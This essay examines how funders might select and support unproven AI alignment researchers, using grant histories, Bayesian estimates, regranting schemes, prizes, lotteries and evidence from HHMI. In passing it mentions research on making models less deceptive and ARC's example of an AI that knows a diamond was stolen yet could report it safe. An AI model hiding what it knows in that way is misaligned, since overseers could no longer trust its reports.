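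He kept working on natural abstractions, later with a collaborator, David Lorell, and turned to a mathematical theory of when two minds must share a concept. If the grant was meant to help him stay productive, it worked. It is still unknown whether the theory will help make a very capable AI system safe, and a $35,000 grant can account for only a small part of the outcome either way.

The fund took a bigger risk in the same round on Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who had little record in AI safety and was "pretty unknown to all of us", as Hubinger put it. It gave him $2,491 to study how evolution produced altruism in humans and what that might teach alignment researchers. Hubinger liked his choice of question, had talked to him and knew the person Carauleanu would be working with.

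Carauleanu later led research on self-other overlap, a method that trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, with the aim of making it less deceptive. That is an encouraging result for such a small bet. But it is one case, easy to pick out in hindsight, and the later research had other support. Researchers can also test the method on existing models, so the case is weaker evidence about bets on pure theory.

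One grant was 14 times as large as the other. Hubinger said the bar was lower for Carauleanu because he had asked for so little, though Hubinger didn't give this much weight. A funder that follows this pattern gives known people enough to live on, but gives unknown people only enough for a short piece of writing. This limits the funder's losses, but the funder rarely learns what an unknown person could do in two years.

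### Later evaluations

The fund grew quickly after that round, from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 between March 2022 and March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Evaluations of the results lagged behind. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the fund to donors because it had good applicants, a sound basic process for selecting them and plenty of room for more money. These are reasons to expect good results, but the evaluators did not claim to have measured the research itself. Asked what had happened to people who got grants to learn new skills, a representative of the fund said that it had nothing public but was evaluating past grants. Internal checks had suggested that such grants were often pretty useful.

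*Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $1,500 grant that paid for computing time on Joshua Clymer's first technical AI safety project. He and his co-authors published a paper and a benchmark showing that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks do not automatically do so on hard ones. That is a good result for $1,500, but this was one of the grants the fund chose to highlight in its own report, so we can't tell from it how many similar grants produced nothing.

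The same report describes a disagreement about a larger success. The fund had paid independent researchers to work on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Linchuan Zhang, the main author, thought that the work on these tools by independent researchers and the AI company Anthropic was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. He also believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the fund's grantees. A senior figure in the field strongly objected, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it provided enough evidence for others to build on, while the independent research did not.

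Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the expertise to judge. The research was empirical work on existing models and only about a year old. Even as an experienced grant-maker, he still couldn't say whether his fund had produced a hit.

### Whether grant-makers have already tried this

In a LessWrong thread about money for young researchers, a sceptic called the funding choice a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull costs money and teaches her something about that machine, so she has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one she has found.

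The sceptic thought that grant-makers had funded early-career researchers many times without any field-changing research yet. This impression came mostly from knowing people who had received grants to learn skills or change careers, especially from the Long-Term Future Fund. The sceptic had also seen people get grants to continue their research after MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, and relatively little seemed to have come of it. The sceptic had benefited from this kind of support and did not want to abolish it. Everyone had known that the odds were poor, so the failures justified only a small change of mind and a somewhat higher bar for grants.

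The Beta distribution is a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. Its two parameters behave like counts of past successes and failures, and the best estimate of the rate is the first divided by their sum. A funder that starts from Beta(1, 99) expects 1 success in 100 grants. After 50 failures, it has Beta(1, 149) and expects 1 in 150, or 0.67%. At $60,000 a grant, the cost per expected success rises from $6 million to $9 million.

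How much the estimate changes depends on how confident the funder was in it at first. Beta(10, 990) also has an average of 1% but represents much more confidence, so 50 failures lower the average only to 0.95%. Beta(0.1, 9.9) represents very little confidence, and the same failures lower its average from 1% to 0.17%. Two people can therefore start with the same estimate, see the same failures and reasonably disagree about whether to continue.

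Failures are hard to count because research on a problem without agreed methods may take many years to show its value, and most of the grants in question were recent. If a good project had only a one-in-five chance of looking successful by now, 50 apparent failures would provide about as much evidence as 10 real ones, and would lower the first estimate only to about 0.91%.

Someone else in the thread objected that these grants had not really tried the proposal, which was to support creative people for longer, with fewer required outputs, and to have experienced alignment researchers choose them. Most of the grants had paid for newcomers to learn skills or pursue existing agendas. The sceptic agreed that the proposal was a different approach and would be a great programme to run.

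That reply is fair but incomplete. Applicants to the new programme would probably overlap with the old grantees, and they would face the same problems, so the old results should count as some evidence. Someone who gives each old grant a fifth of the weight of a trial of the new programme would again arrive at about 0.91%. Supporters may also explain away every failure by saying that the programme was not done properly. They could guard against this by stating in advance which features a fair trial needs and how much failure would change their minds.

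### Recognising a success

A venture capitalist learns which companies succeeded from the money they return. Hits-based giving also depends on knowing which bets succeeded, because the funder accepts many failures to find a rare success, which it then has to notice and support.

Alignment has no equivalent of a financial return to show which bets succeeded. Another LessWrong exchange, about whether governments should fund the field, included a comparison with cancer research. Cancer researchers may waste a great deal of money, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Nobody can yet run such a trial on an AI system far more capable than humans. One participant warned that a large influx of money would produce so much useless work that the useful work would be hard to find. The participant likened this to a story in which a farmer ties a ribbon round the tree where a leprechaun's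 gold is buried, goes to get a shovel, and returns to find a ribbon on every tree.

This could happen with the error rates from the earlier example of expert assessors. Suppose 1 in 100 grants produces a real advance, and experts recognise a real advance 80% of the time but also mistake 5% of the other results for real advances. On average, they will celebrate nearly six results from 100 grants, and only about one in seven of those will be real. A funder that pays for more work on every celebrated result will spend most of its follow-up money on mistakes, and newcomers will study those mistakes too.

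An opponent in the exchange thought this was too pessimistic. France has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, almost as many as the United States, and the opponent gave much of the credit to its many secure, publicly funded research posts. On this view, giving a larger number of capable people time to think leads to more good work, without anyone having to predict who will succeed. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs. Someone pointed out that a paper on alignment may contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems, and checking the proof won't reveal that.

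How serious the objection is depends on what a grant is for. If other researchers on a hard problem can use good work that the funder can't identify, the grant keeps some of its value. People may also agree about partial results. A proof that a popular approach can't work is easier to judge than a claim to have solved the problem, and it saves other researchers time. The objection is strongest against the venture capital approach of making many small bets and then expanding the winners.

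Coefficient Giving avoids the difficulty by refusing to fund projects whose success it can't describe. But the same LessWrong exchange included the argument that dangers people can see coming are the easiest to fix, so the worst dangers will tend to lie where feedback is poor. If that is right, a funder that requires a clear sign of success will direct its money away from the problems it most wants solved. The argument may overstate the connection, since feedback can also be poor because a problem is badly posed or doesn't matter.

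### Applicants whom others have turned down

Funding people whom others overlook is also risky because some of them were overlooked for good reasons. Economists call this adverse selection. The applicants who reach a funder last include a disproportionate share of those whom better-informed funders rejected. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Zhang, writing as Linch, describes projects that looked good at first but that his fund declined, often because of surprising private information. A funder without that information may think others have overlooked a good project.

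Suppose 10% of projects are good, and a typical funder rejects half of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. If three funders have independently rejected a project, the chance that it is good falls from 10% to about 2%. But if all three rejected it because the applicant had no degree, their decisions count as one rejection at most, and the chance falls only to about 6%. If having a degree doesn't predict success at this kind of work, the chance stays at 10%.

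In a 2021 report, Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, explained that he often hesitated to fund doctorates because strong students could usually get money elsewhere, so his applicants would disproportionately be people whom other funders had rejected. He nevertheless supported a $250,000 grant to Amon Elders, who had offers from five universities but was ineligible for most other funding. His reasoning applies to many unconventional applicants too. A lack of other funding is weak evidence about an applicant's ability if a formal rule excluded her, and stronger evidence if several people read her work carefully and declined to fund it.

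An unproven applicant with no history of rejection may simply be new. Adverse selection is a problem mainly for projects that have been around for a while and that other funders know about, and a funder can ask those other funders what they know. In a comment on Zhang's post, another grant-maker compared two attitudes to this risk. A university choosing a class needs a high average, because its reputation and the students' experience of each other depend on it. An early-stage investor cares most about not missing the one company that grows a thousandfold, and will accept 99 failures to find it. The grant-maker thought the investor was the better model. This is less convincing when a bad grant can do harm, for instance by exposing dangerous information or giving a small field a bad name, and some of the private information that funders hold is about such harms.

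Readily available funding may also change who applies. The sceptic in the bandit thread thought that there were more "grifters" now that more people knew about the money. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund received 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. More opportunists could explain that increase, but so could growing concern about AI. At the end of 2022 the fund raised its bar to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. It did so because it had less money available, and Bergal did not blame worse applicants.

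If opportunists with no chance of success got a third of all grants, the average success rate would fall from 1% to 0.67%, just as it did after 50 failures. That loss might be tolerable. A modest stipend also has limited appeal to anyone who could earn more as a software engineer, although it may appeal strongly to people with few other options. People who sincerely believe in a bad idea are more troubling. They are far more common than fraudsters in most fields, and when a problem has no agreed standards, assessors may struggle to tell them from the researchers the programme was set up to find.

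### If AI soon automates research

All of these calculations count a success in ten years as equal to one today, which may be a serious mistake. AI agents can already write research code and run experiments. If they become able to do all of the research, a newcomer who needs several years to become productive may be too late to matter.

Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that AI takes over a researcher's work. A project that needs five years to produce results then has a 33% chance of finishing before that happens. This reduces a 1% chance of success to 0.33% and triples the cost per expected success to about $18 million. A two-year project keeps 64% of its value. Anyone who expects automation soon should therefore prefer people who can contribute quickly, which in practice means people with experience. The money may also do more good later, when it could pay for computers to run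 many automated researchers.

The usual reply is that AI will help least where the question is unclear. An automated researcher can try thousands of variations and keep whatever scores best, but someone has to decide how to score them. The organisers of the contest to make a language model give honest medical advice would have a way to do this, but someone trying to work out what it means for a system to have a goal does not, and running more attempts won't create one. On this view, automation will first speed up work that is already easy to measure, and the neglected questions might then become the field's bottleneck.

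I would not lean too hard on this reply, one might think, since "least" can still be a lot.

AI systems can help people who work on foundations by suggesting definitions, looking for counterexamples and checking proofs. But leaving alignment to machines would be a problem if human experts can't tell good conceptual work from bad, because they would have the same trouble with an AI system's work and much more of it to read. A critic on LessWrong has accused Open Philanthropy of relying on AI to help with alignment while paying mostly for techniques that will not work on systems far more capable than humans. If the critic is right, people who can judge conceptual work will become more valuable as automation advances, and they take years to train.

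Short timelines are a clearer reason against funding slow projects than against funding the people who might do them. A young researcher who spends two years on the meaning of "goal" may never finish her theory, but may learn enough to notice when an AI system's answer is wrong. This benefit is speculative and depends on her having learned something true.

A funder also has to compare these grants with uses of money outside alignment research. The person who defended longer, freer grants in the bandit thread thought such grants were mostly a waste overall, because alignment was too hard to solve in time. This person preferred to spend the money on delaying very capable AI and on making humans more intelligent. A delay would also give slow research more time to produce results.

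## Ways to choose people without relying on credentials

A funder that wants to back unproven researchers still has to choose among them. The person who started the LessWrong thread about money for young researchers argued that grant-makers should give money to anyone with an idea and ask no questions, because thousands of talented young people can't prove their talent. Others were less trusting. Even the commenter who wanted longer and freer grants agreed that the bar had to be high, but wanted it to be "differently shaped", and suggested two ways of choosing people that don't depend on degrees or project plans.

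### Watching how someone's thinking develops

One suggestion was to judge people by how their thinking develops over at least a year of light mentorship. A mentor reads their writing, raises objections, and sees whether they repair the argument, give it up, or repeat it in different words. A single proposal, however good, can't show how someone would respond to objections.

The commenter also said a mentor should look for newcomers who keep asking why a question seemed central, what people could do if they understood the answer, and whether there is a way round the question if they don't. The commenter thought people with this habit usually stop extending existing theory and move towards the harder problems underneath.

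Under this proposal, good criticism counts as much as a new idea. Suppose there are 1,000 possible approaches to a problem and nobody knows which one works. A researcher who tests one and fails rules out only that one, while a researcher who proves that no approach of a certain kind can work may rule out 500. The proof is far more useful in a field that has made little progress, but an application form that asks for a research plan has no place to describe it.

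Criticism is also easier to fake. Another LessWrong user complained that posts about what research should aim for get hundreds of points there, while posts that try to get there receive a handful and a comment saying they failed. Someone replied that many posts of the first kind are ignored too. But if the complaint is even partly right, a mentor who rewards criticism will attract people who are good at sounding deep. Asking what a criticism rules out, and for whom, would help the mentor spot them.

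The sceptic in the funding thread wanted newcomers to study and build on past agent foundations research first, having spent too long hunting for novel ideas while misunderstanding what makes alignment hard. The commenter disagreed, arguing that most people who study that research miss its main lessons and that much of it is unnecessary. A mentor's view on this strongly affects whether the mentor sees a newcomer who ignores the literature as independent or lost.

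Grant-makers don't usually spend long on any one application, according to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, so a year of mentoring would take far more time per candidate. If a mentor spends an hour reading and an hour talking every two weeks, each candidate takes 52 hours a year. Twenty candidates would take more than 1,000 hours, or about half of a senior researcher's working time. Several people in another LessWrong discussion thought that most of those able to mentor were already doing it, so more funding may not provide those hours. However, the time would give candidates supervision as well as help to select them.

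This method suits people who think well but slowly, and whose early work would look insignificant to an outsider. It can fail if the mentor comes to like the candidate, or if the candidate learns to produce whatever the mentor likes. As a check, a second reader who has never met the candidate could go through the year's notes. A larger gap is that the proposal doesn't say how to decide who gets a mentor.

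### Tokens for experienced researchers

The same commenter also suggested giving each established alignment researcher five "tokens", each of which would fund one person for two years, no questions asked, and perhaps for longer if light mentorship went well. The researcher would not have to justify the choice to a grant-maker, and the recipient would not have to present a vague idea as a project.

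At $60,000 a year, one holder's tokens would cost $600,000. Ten holders could fund 50 people for $6 million, the cost of 100 one-year grants in the earlier example. Choosing people would add almost no cost, since holders would mostly pick people they already knew. The limited supply of tokens should also make holders careful, because a token spent on a friend can't go to someone better.

Part of the appeal is that the people choosing would do research themselves. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Austin Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he doesn't really believe in grant-making as a specialised profession, because full-time grant-makers lose the experience that good judgement depends on. But good researchers may not want the job. One LessWrong commenter observed that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and John Wentworth, seemed to spend little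 or no time assessing other people's research. They might be more willing to use a token, since that takes less effort than reading 50 applications, but they might also leave it unused.

Tokens favour people who have already impressed a holder in conversation, so they don't help a self-taught 20-year-old who has never met one. They also shift the reliance on credentials from recipients to holders, since somebody has to decide who is established enough to hold tokens. If all ten holders come from one school of thought, they may all overlook the same things, so the funder should choose holders who disagree with each other. And "no questions asked" makes it hard to learn who chooses well, unless the funder publishes what became of each holder's picks.

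### Nomination and regranting

Regranting is the closest thing to tokens that funders have tried at any scale. Manifund, a charity that runs an online funding platform, started a regranting programme in 2023. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* argues that one person can decide faster than a committee and can draw on contacts that a central funder lacks. A regrantor finds or hears about a project, decides alone whether to fund it, and explains the decision in public. Manifund checks that it can lawfully make the grant and that the project isn't obviously harmful, but does not judge the research again.

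A regrantor acting alone can make a bet that a committee would have trouble agreeing on. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, the regrantor thought some of the programme's "blue sky" research was unlikely to succeed. He valued it mainly for futures he considered less likely than his main forecast, such as one where early AI systems turn out to be useless for alignment research. Funding it was a hedge against his own forecast being wrong, and few review forms include such hedging as a criterion. However, PIBBSS was already established and publicly seeking funding, so he did not have to discover it.

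Finding unknown people takes more work. One reader of *Alignment Fellowship*, a LessWrong post by a donor looking for people to fund, had sought out someone with a mathematics PhD and paid $12,000 for roughly a year of their study. The recipient went on to help discover "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make language models behave strangely, and the write-up was for a time among the most upvoted research on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for specialists. The reader thought that frugal geniuses were not that rare "if you hang out in the right places". This is one success, reported by the person who paid for it, and the recipient had a doctorate. Still, it shows that a regrantor can approach someone who hasn't applied.

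Finding people through networks can shut out strangers, who can earn a degree but can't apply to join a regrantor's network. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, published on LessWrong in March 2026, advises funders to work out which projects ought to exist and then make them happen. It adds that most great ideas come from a grant-maker's network. TsviBT, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has noted that many organisations tell people not to apply because they give only to friends, to people they find themselves or to those who already have funding.

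FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, says in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because its capacity to evaluate is limited. It gives out money from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant and plans to add public requests for proposals. FAR.AI welcomes independent researchers, but all four grantees it lists are at universities (Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich). Four grants are too few to prove a bias, and universities do good work on the subjects of these grants, such as protecting models from attack. But experts mostly know other people with institutional positions, so a funder that replaces its degree requirement with nominations can end up choosing much the same people.

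Letting a single enthusiast fund a project also leads to a form of the winner's curse, because the regrantor who pays is the one with the most optimistic estimate. If ten regrantors estimate the value of the same project, with independent and normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* recommends checking with other grant-makers and experts. A regrantor can learn from asking them for facts, such as whether the applicant finished her last project, but asking whether they would fund it brings back decision by committee.

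### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to keep the lone enthusiast and add some discipline. It distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through a system called the S-process, which Habryka helped to build. He explained the steps to Chen:

1. Organisations apply, and several recommenders read the applications.
2. Each recommender sets an order of priority for a wide range of budgets. It shows where her first $10,000 would go, where the next would go, and so on.
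3. The funder decides how much money to send through each recommender.
4. Software simulates the resulting grants, so that the funder can see what an extra million dollars would buy before committing it.

If a recommender's first choice has already been funded by another recommender, her money goes to the next organisation on her list. This tempts recommenders to rank a popular organisation low and let somebody else pay for it. The funder decides last, partly to catch this, and can withdraw money from a recommender whose reasoning looks poor.

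One recommender's support can be enough to fund a project if each recommender has a separate budget. Suppose three recommenders rank 20 projects that cost $100,000 each, and one of them puts an odd project first while the other two put it last. Its average rank is about 14, so a committee that funded the nine projects with the best average ranks would almost certainly turn it down. If the funder instead trusts each recommender with $300,000, the one who ranked the odd project first can spend her first $100,000 on it, and the other two can't stop her.

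In practice, an applicant has to do a lot of work before a recommender's enthusiasm can help. Habryka said that applicants must fill in several overlapping forms and win a "speculation grant", a quick grant that a single approved grantor can make, to be eligible for the main round. Chen, who has applied himself and cares about funding processes more than nearly anyone, called it the most complicated application he had ever seen. Unlike an organisation, a young researcher with an odd idea has no staff to handle the application for her, and may reasonably give up.

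Speculation grants are a good idea because somebody with a good project might get $50,000 almost immediately, and because the fund later judges the grantors on their choices, which gives them a reason to choose well. But the organisers can still overrule the grantors. Habryka complained that SFF had recently blocked all speculation grants to advocacy groups, even though about 25 organisations had been expecting money.

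He also objected to SFF's wish that every recommender read every application, which can mean hundreds, and would rather let them specialise. He is surely right about the workload, but the rule has some merit for an unknown applicant. If six people read her application and each has a 10% chance of loving it, the chance that at least one does is about 47%. If one specialist reads it, the chance is 10%, or perhaps 20% if the specialist understands it better.

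### Asking the whole community

*Alignment Fellowship* describes a donor's plan to avoid grant-makers and fund about three people for two years each to work on whatever they liked. Every member of the Alignment Forum would get a vote, which they could pass to someone else. Anyone in the world could be nominated, including members.

Most readers liked the fellowship but disliked the election, which they said would replace applications with self-promotion and lead researchers to write posts to win votes. One suggested a prediction market in which people bet on which proposals a busy expert such as Yudkowsky or Wentworth would like best. The donor would then fund the market's favourites unless the expert objected. This would save the expert time, but another reader pointed out that it would put anyone exploring the expert's blind spots at a disadvantage.

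A third reader proposed trust ratings, using a method called EigenTrust. Each participant divides her trust among the people whose judgement she respects, and a person's score depends on how much trust she receives and on the scores of those who give it. In symbols,

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

where t is the list of everyone's scores, C records what share of her trust each person gives to each other person, p spreads trust over a chosen starting group, and a is the share that returns to that group at each step.

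Suppose the starting group is two well-known researchers, Ana and Ben, and a is 0.2. Ben gives all his trust to Ana. Ana gives half of hers to Ben and half to Nina, whom nobody else knows. Nina has rated nobody, so her trust is split equally between Ana and Ben. The scores settle at 46% for Ana, 36% for Ben and 18% for Nina. The method is attractive because one endorsement can give an unknown researcher half of Ben's score. It also makes a network's influence visible, and anyone can recalculate the scores from a different starting group. But newcomers still need to know someone in the network, so without Ana's endorsement Nina would score zero, however good her work.

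Somebody else suggested a lower-tech plan. The donor would choose about ten wise and independent people, keep their identities secret even from each other, and ask each to name one person per place. Candidates couldn't lobby nominators they couldn't identify, and the donor wouldn't have to wait for a consensus. The donor liked the secrecy but did not feel able to do more than a "vibe-check" when making the final choice. Most rich people would have the same difficulty, which is why they end up relying on someone else's judgement.

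### Prizes for finished work

Prize judges can assess the work without considering who did it, and entrants don't need a degree or connections. Two AI alignment prizes have run on a reasonable scale, with rather different results.

Slepnev and Mowshowitz, two LessWrong writers, ran the AI Alignment Prize from November 2017 to the end of 2018 with money from Paul Christiano. The first round drew more than 40 entries, and the organisers were so pleased that they raised the total from $5,000 to $15,000 and divided it among six winners. Interest then fell. In the third round 12 people entered and two won, sharing $10,000, and the prize ended after the fourth round.

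People on LessWrong discussed why. One entrant suspected that about 30 people had entered the first round, seen how polished the winning entries were, and been discouraged. Others felt that the money went to established researchers who would have done the work anyway. One person counted 16 awards and could not find a winner who had been working full-time on something other than alignment.

One winner corrected this. He had been a student working on molecule design and had developed his idea in five to ten spare hours a week, on walks and in boring classes. He has since become a professional alignment researcher. Another winner said that without the prize, an essay setting out a research agenda would have come out much later, if at all, because its author disliked publishing anything without theorems. So the prize did draw out some work from people who were already thinking about alignment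 and had time to write.

The money explains part of this. One person who didn't enter estimated that a winning entry would have taken about a month. The third round paid an average of $833 per entrant, while a $60,000 stipend guarantees $5,000 a month. One organiser doubted that offering ten times as much would help, expecting it to attract mostly bad entries. A defender of the prize thought that critics had given up too early. If newcomers need a year to become good enough to win, they will start only if they believe the prize will still exist when they finish, so a funder should commit in advance to running it for several years. By the end of the discussion, the organiser had come to think that beginners need gradual rewards and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might be a better use of the money.

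The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, ran a more focused contest in early 2022. The problem was "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief steals the diamond and fools the camera, a person looking at the picture would say that the diamond is safe. The AI may know that it is gone, and the task is to train the AI to say so. ARC asked for training methods and tested each one by looking for a conceivable case in which the AI would instead learn to say what a person would believe.

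ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. More than a quarter of the proposals won something, and ARC paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal received. Sam Marks, a doctoral student in mathematics who won $20,000, later became an alignment researcher at Anthropic. None of the proposals solved the problem, and many used the same few ideas, so ARC could answer each group of similar proposals with a single counterexample.

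ARC could judge nearly 200 entries quickly because it had already done the difficult work of turning a vague worry into a question with a test. ARC could find out in an afternoon that a proposal failed. This made the contest unusually fair to outsiders, but entrants had to accept ARC's way of posing the question. Someone who needs two years to find out whether "goal" is the right concept can't enter a contest like this, though they would be the natural choice to set the question for the next one.

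Prizes also require entrants to support themselves while they work, which favours students and people with savings. TsviBT has suggested a milder version of the same test, "proof of novel work", in which applicants show that they have already done something about the problem that others have not, perhaps a careful write-up or a small useful project. This would take weeks of unpaid work instead of months, and would deter most opportunists. A funder could reduce the burden further by paying a few hundred dollars for the write-up.

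### Lotteries

If reviewers can tell bad applications from reasonable ones but can't rank the reasonable ones, they might as well choose among those by lottery. The NIH panels could barely rank their strong applications, so a lottery at that stage would lose very little.

Several science funders have used lotteries to help choose which research to fund. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has given "Explorer" grants of NZ$150,000 for research that might transform a field. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is viable and potentially transformative, and a random draw selects from those that qualify. In 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany added a draw to a programme for daring ideas. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't choose between proposals, and the British Academy began drawing among good applications for small grants in 2022.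 The Academy later reported that its awards were going to researchers from a wider range of institutions and ethnic backgrounds.

In a survey of applicants to the New Zealand scheme, published in 2020, 63% favoured the lottery and 25% opposed it. Support was higher among people who had won. Only 40% supported using lotteries for other kinds of grant, with 37% against. Most applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application, so it had saved the reviewers' time more than theirs. All this evidence concerns fairness, popularity and effort, not whether lotteries find better research, and most of the people in these draws were already academics.

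A lottery helps unconventional researchers because it doesn't depend on reviewers' taste. If every panel ranks an applicant's idea just below the funding line, she will never get a grant, however often she applies. In a lottery with a 20% chance each time, she has a 67% chance of at least one grant in five attempts. Losing a lottery also doesn't reflect on her, whereas being ranked 53rd for 50 places counts against an applicant the next time she applies.

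But a lottery's results depend on the threshold for entering it. The fallible assessors in the earlier example would pass about 57 of 1,000 applicants, 8 of them capable. Twenty grants drawn from those 57 would reach about 3 capable people, while twenty drawn from all 1,000 would probably reach none. In agent foundations, where reviewers may not agree on what a reasonable application looks like, the threshold could let almost everyone through or quietly reintroduce the reviewers' taste, which the draw was supposed to remove. Easy entry would also encourage people to submit many applications, so a funder would need to limit the number per person.

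I think the most persuasive reason to draw lots in this field is that it lets a funder measure the effect of its grants. Because chance alone separates the winners from the losers, the funder can compare the two groups five years later. A few dozen grants might be enough to show a large effect on whether people stay in the field, though measuring the effect on rare breakthroughs would take thousands. A small lottery could also provide the entry point that trajectory assessment lacks, by deciding who gets a mentor for the first year.

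The table gives my rough judgement of each method as its supporters describe it. Unpaid time is the time an applicant has to put in before being paid anything.

| Method | Cost of choosing | Unpaid time | Dependence on contacts | Suitability for work with no early output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory under a mentor | High, about 50 hours a person | Up to a year, unless the funder pays for it | High at the start, then low | Good |
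| Tokens | Very low | Almost none | Very high | Good |
| Regranting and nomination | Low | Little | High | Good if the regrantor is patient |
| S-process | High, with hundreds of applications to read | Days of form-filling | Moderate | Fair, if one recommender is keen |
| Trust ratings | Low once the system exists | Little | Very high | Fair |
| Prizes | Moderate, and low if the problem has a clear test | Weeks or months | Low | Poor |
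| Lottery above a threshold | Low to moderate | Days | Low | Good if the threshold doesn't require results |

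## How long grants should run, and how much guidance they should bring

The terms of a grant affect what a researcher works on. Suppose a 24-year-old has funding for six months and must show something at the end. She could study what it means for a system to have a goal, which may take two years to get anywhere, or run an experiment on an existing model and write it up by month five. If she studies goals, she will probably have only notes and a few dead ends when she has to apply for more money. The grant therefore gives her a good reason to run the experiment, even though the funder may have chosen her for her unusual question about goals.

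Milestone payments, like those of the UK government's Alignment Project, create the same pressure unless an honest account of what failed can count as a milestone.

### Two years and few required outputs

The LessWrong commenter who suggested mentors and tokens also recommended that people exploring a hard problem get an initial commitment of at least two years, with few required outputs. The funder should also tell them explicitly that it may renew the grant based on how their thinking has developed. This matters as much as the two years. If renewal depends on papers, the researcher will start writing them in her second year, so the longer grant will give her only about twelve months of freedom.

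Short grants do let the funder stop paying for projects that go nowhere. How much this helps depends on how well reviewers can judge unfinished work. Suppose a funder has $3 million and pays each researcher $60,000 a year. It can support 25 people for two years each. If it instead makes six-month grants and renews 60% of them each time, it can fund about 46 people at the start, of whom about 10 will get the full two years.

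Suppose a tenth of the people who start could produce an advance if they had two years. For the short grants to support as many of them for the full two years as the long grants would, reviewers would have to renew these people about 82% of the time and everyone else about 58% of the time at each of three reviews in a row, even though the work may show no results after six months. This would be hard, since the Dutch panellists could barely agree on which of two complete proposals was better.

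The calculation also assumes that nobody changes their research to please the reviewers, which makes short grants look better. But it doesn't count the benefit of short grants for people who discover within months that they dislike the work. A funder could get much of that benefit by making one short trial grant and then a long one, which requires one good decision instead of three.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

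The best evidence on whether longer terms change research again comes from medicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared American life scientists who had appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, with similarly accomplished ones who relied mainly on NIH grants.

| | Standard NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
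| Length | Typically three years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| If not renewed | The money stops | Two more years of support while the scientist looks for other funding |
| Feedback | Some, of uneven quality | Detailed, from eminent scientists |
| What the funder chooses | A project | A person |

In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but unanimously disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH gave him the money but strongly advised him to drop that project. He spent most of his effort on it anyway. It worked within four years, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. By his own account, his funding would have ended abruptly if the data had not arrived in time. Plenty of scientists in his position would have taken the advice. Others may have taken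 the same risk and failed, but such failures are rarely retold.

HHMI doesn't choose people at random, and Azoulay and colleagues had no list of runners-up. They therefore compared the 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, not counting three who withdrew, with similar people among 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated each scientist's probability of appointment, p, from things like earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding and type of laboratory. In the main comparison, they weighted each prize-winner in proportion to p/(1 − p), so one with a 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They removed 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize-winners.

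They also measured how each scientist's output changed after the appointment date, so that fixed differences in talent would cancel out. By this estimate, HHMI appointments raised the number of papers by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%.

The investigators also had more failures than the prize-winners. They published roughly a third more papers that were cited less, relative to other papers of the same year, than anything they had written before their appointment. This suggests that HHMI did more than pick rising stars, since that alone would give little reason to expect more failures. The investigators also moved further from their earlier topics, and NIH reviewers gave their applications worse scores.

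The two groups performed about equally well for the first three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that compared them after two years would have concluded that the generous terms had no effect. HHMI seems to have allowed for this delay by tolerating early failure, though not indefinitely. Publication records had no measurable effect on who kept an appointment at the first review, but they had a clear effect at the second. About 16% of investigators lost their place at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost it at the second.

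It is unclear how much of this applies to a self-taught 24-year-old. Eligible scientists needed a tenured or tenure-track post, a nomination from a research institution and usually an important paper produced without their former supervisor. They typically went on to lead groups of 10 to 25 people. Nobody in the study was learning how to do research, and Azoulay and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to less talented scientists. HHMI also gave its investigators a lot of money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH-funded scientists. The selection panels may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new anyway.

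The HHMI terms came as a bundle, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Investigators received long appointments and a lenient first review, but they also presented their work at annual meetings and defended it before a panel of outside scientists. The economic theory behind the study treats both rewards for eventual success and this kind of feedback as important, because someone exploring without feedback may spend too long on a bad idea. The HHMI study therefore supports long grants with serious criticism, but provides little evidence about long grants without it.

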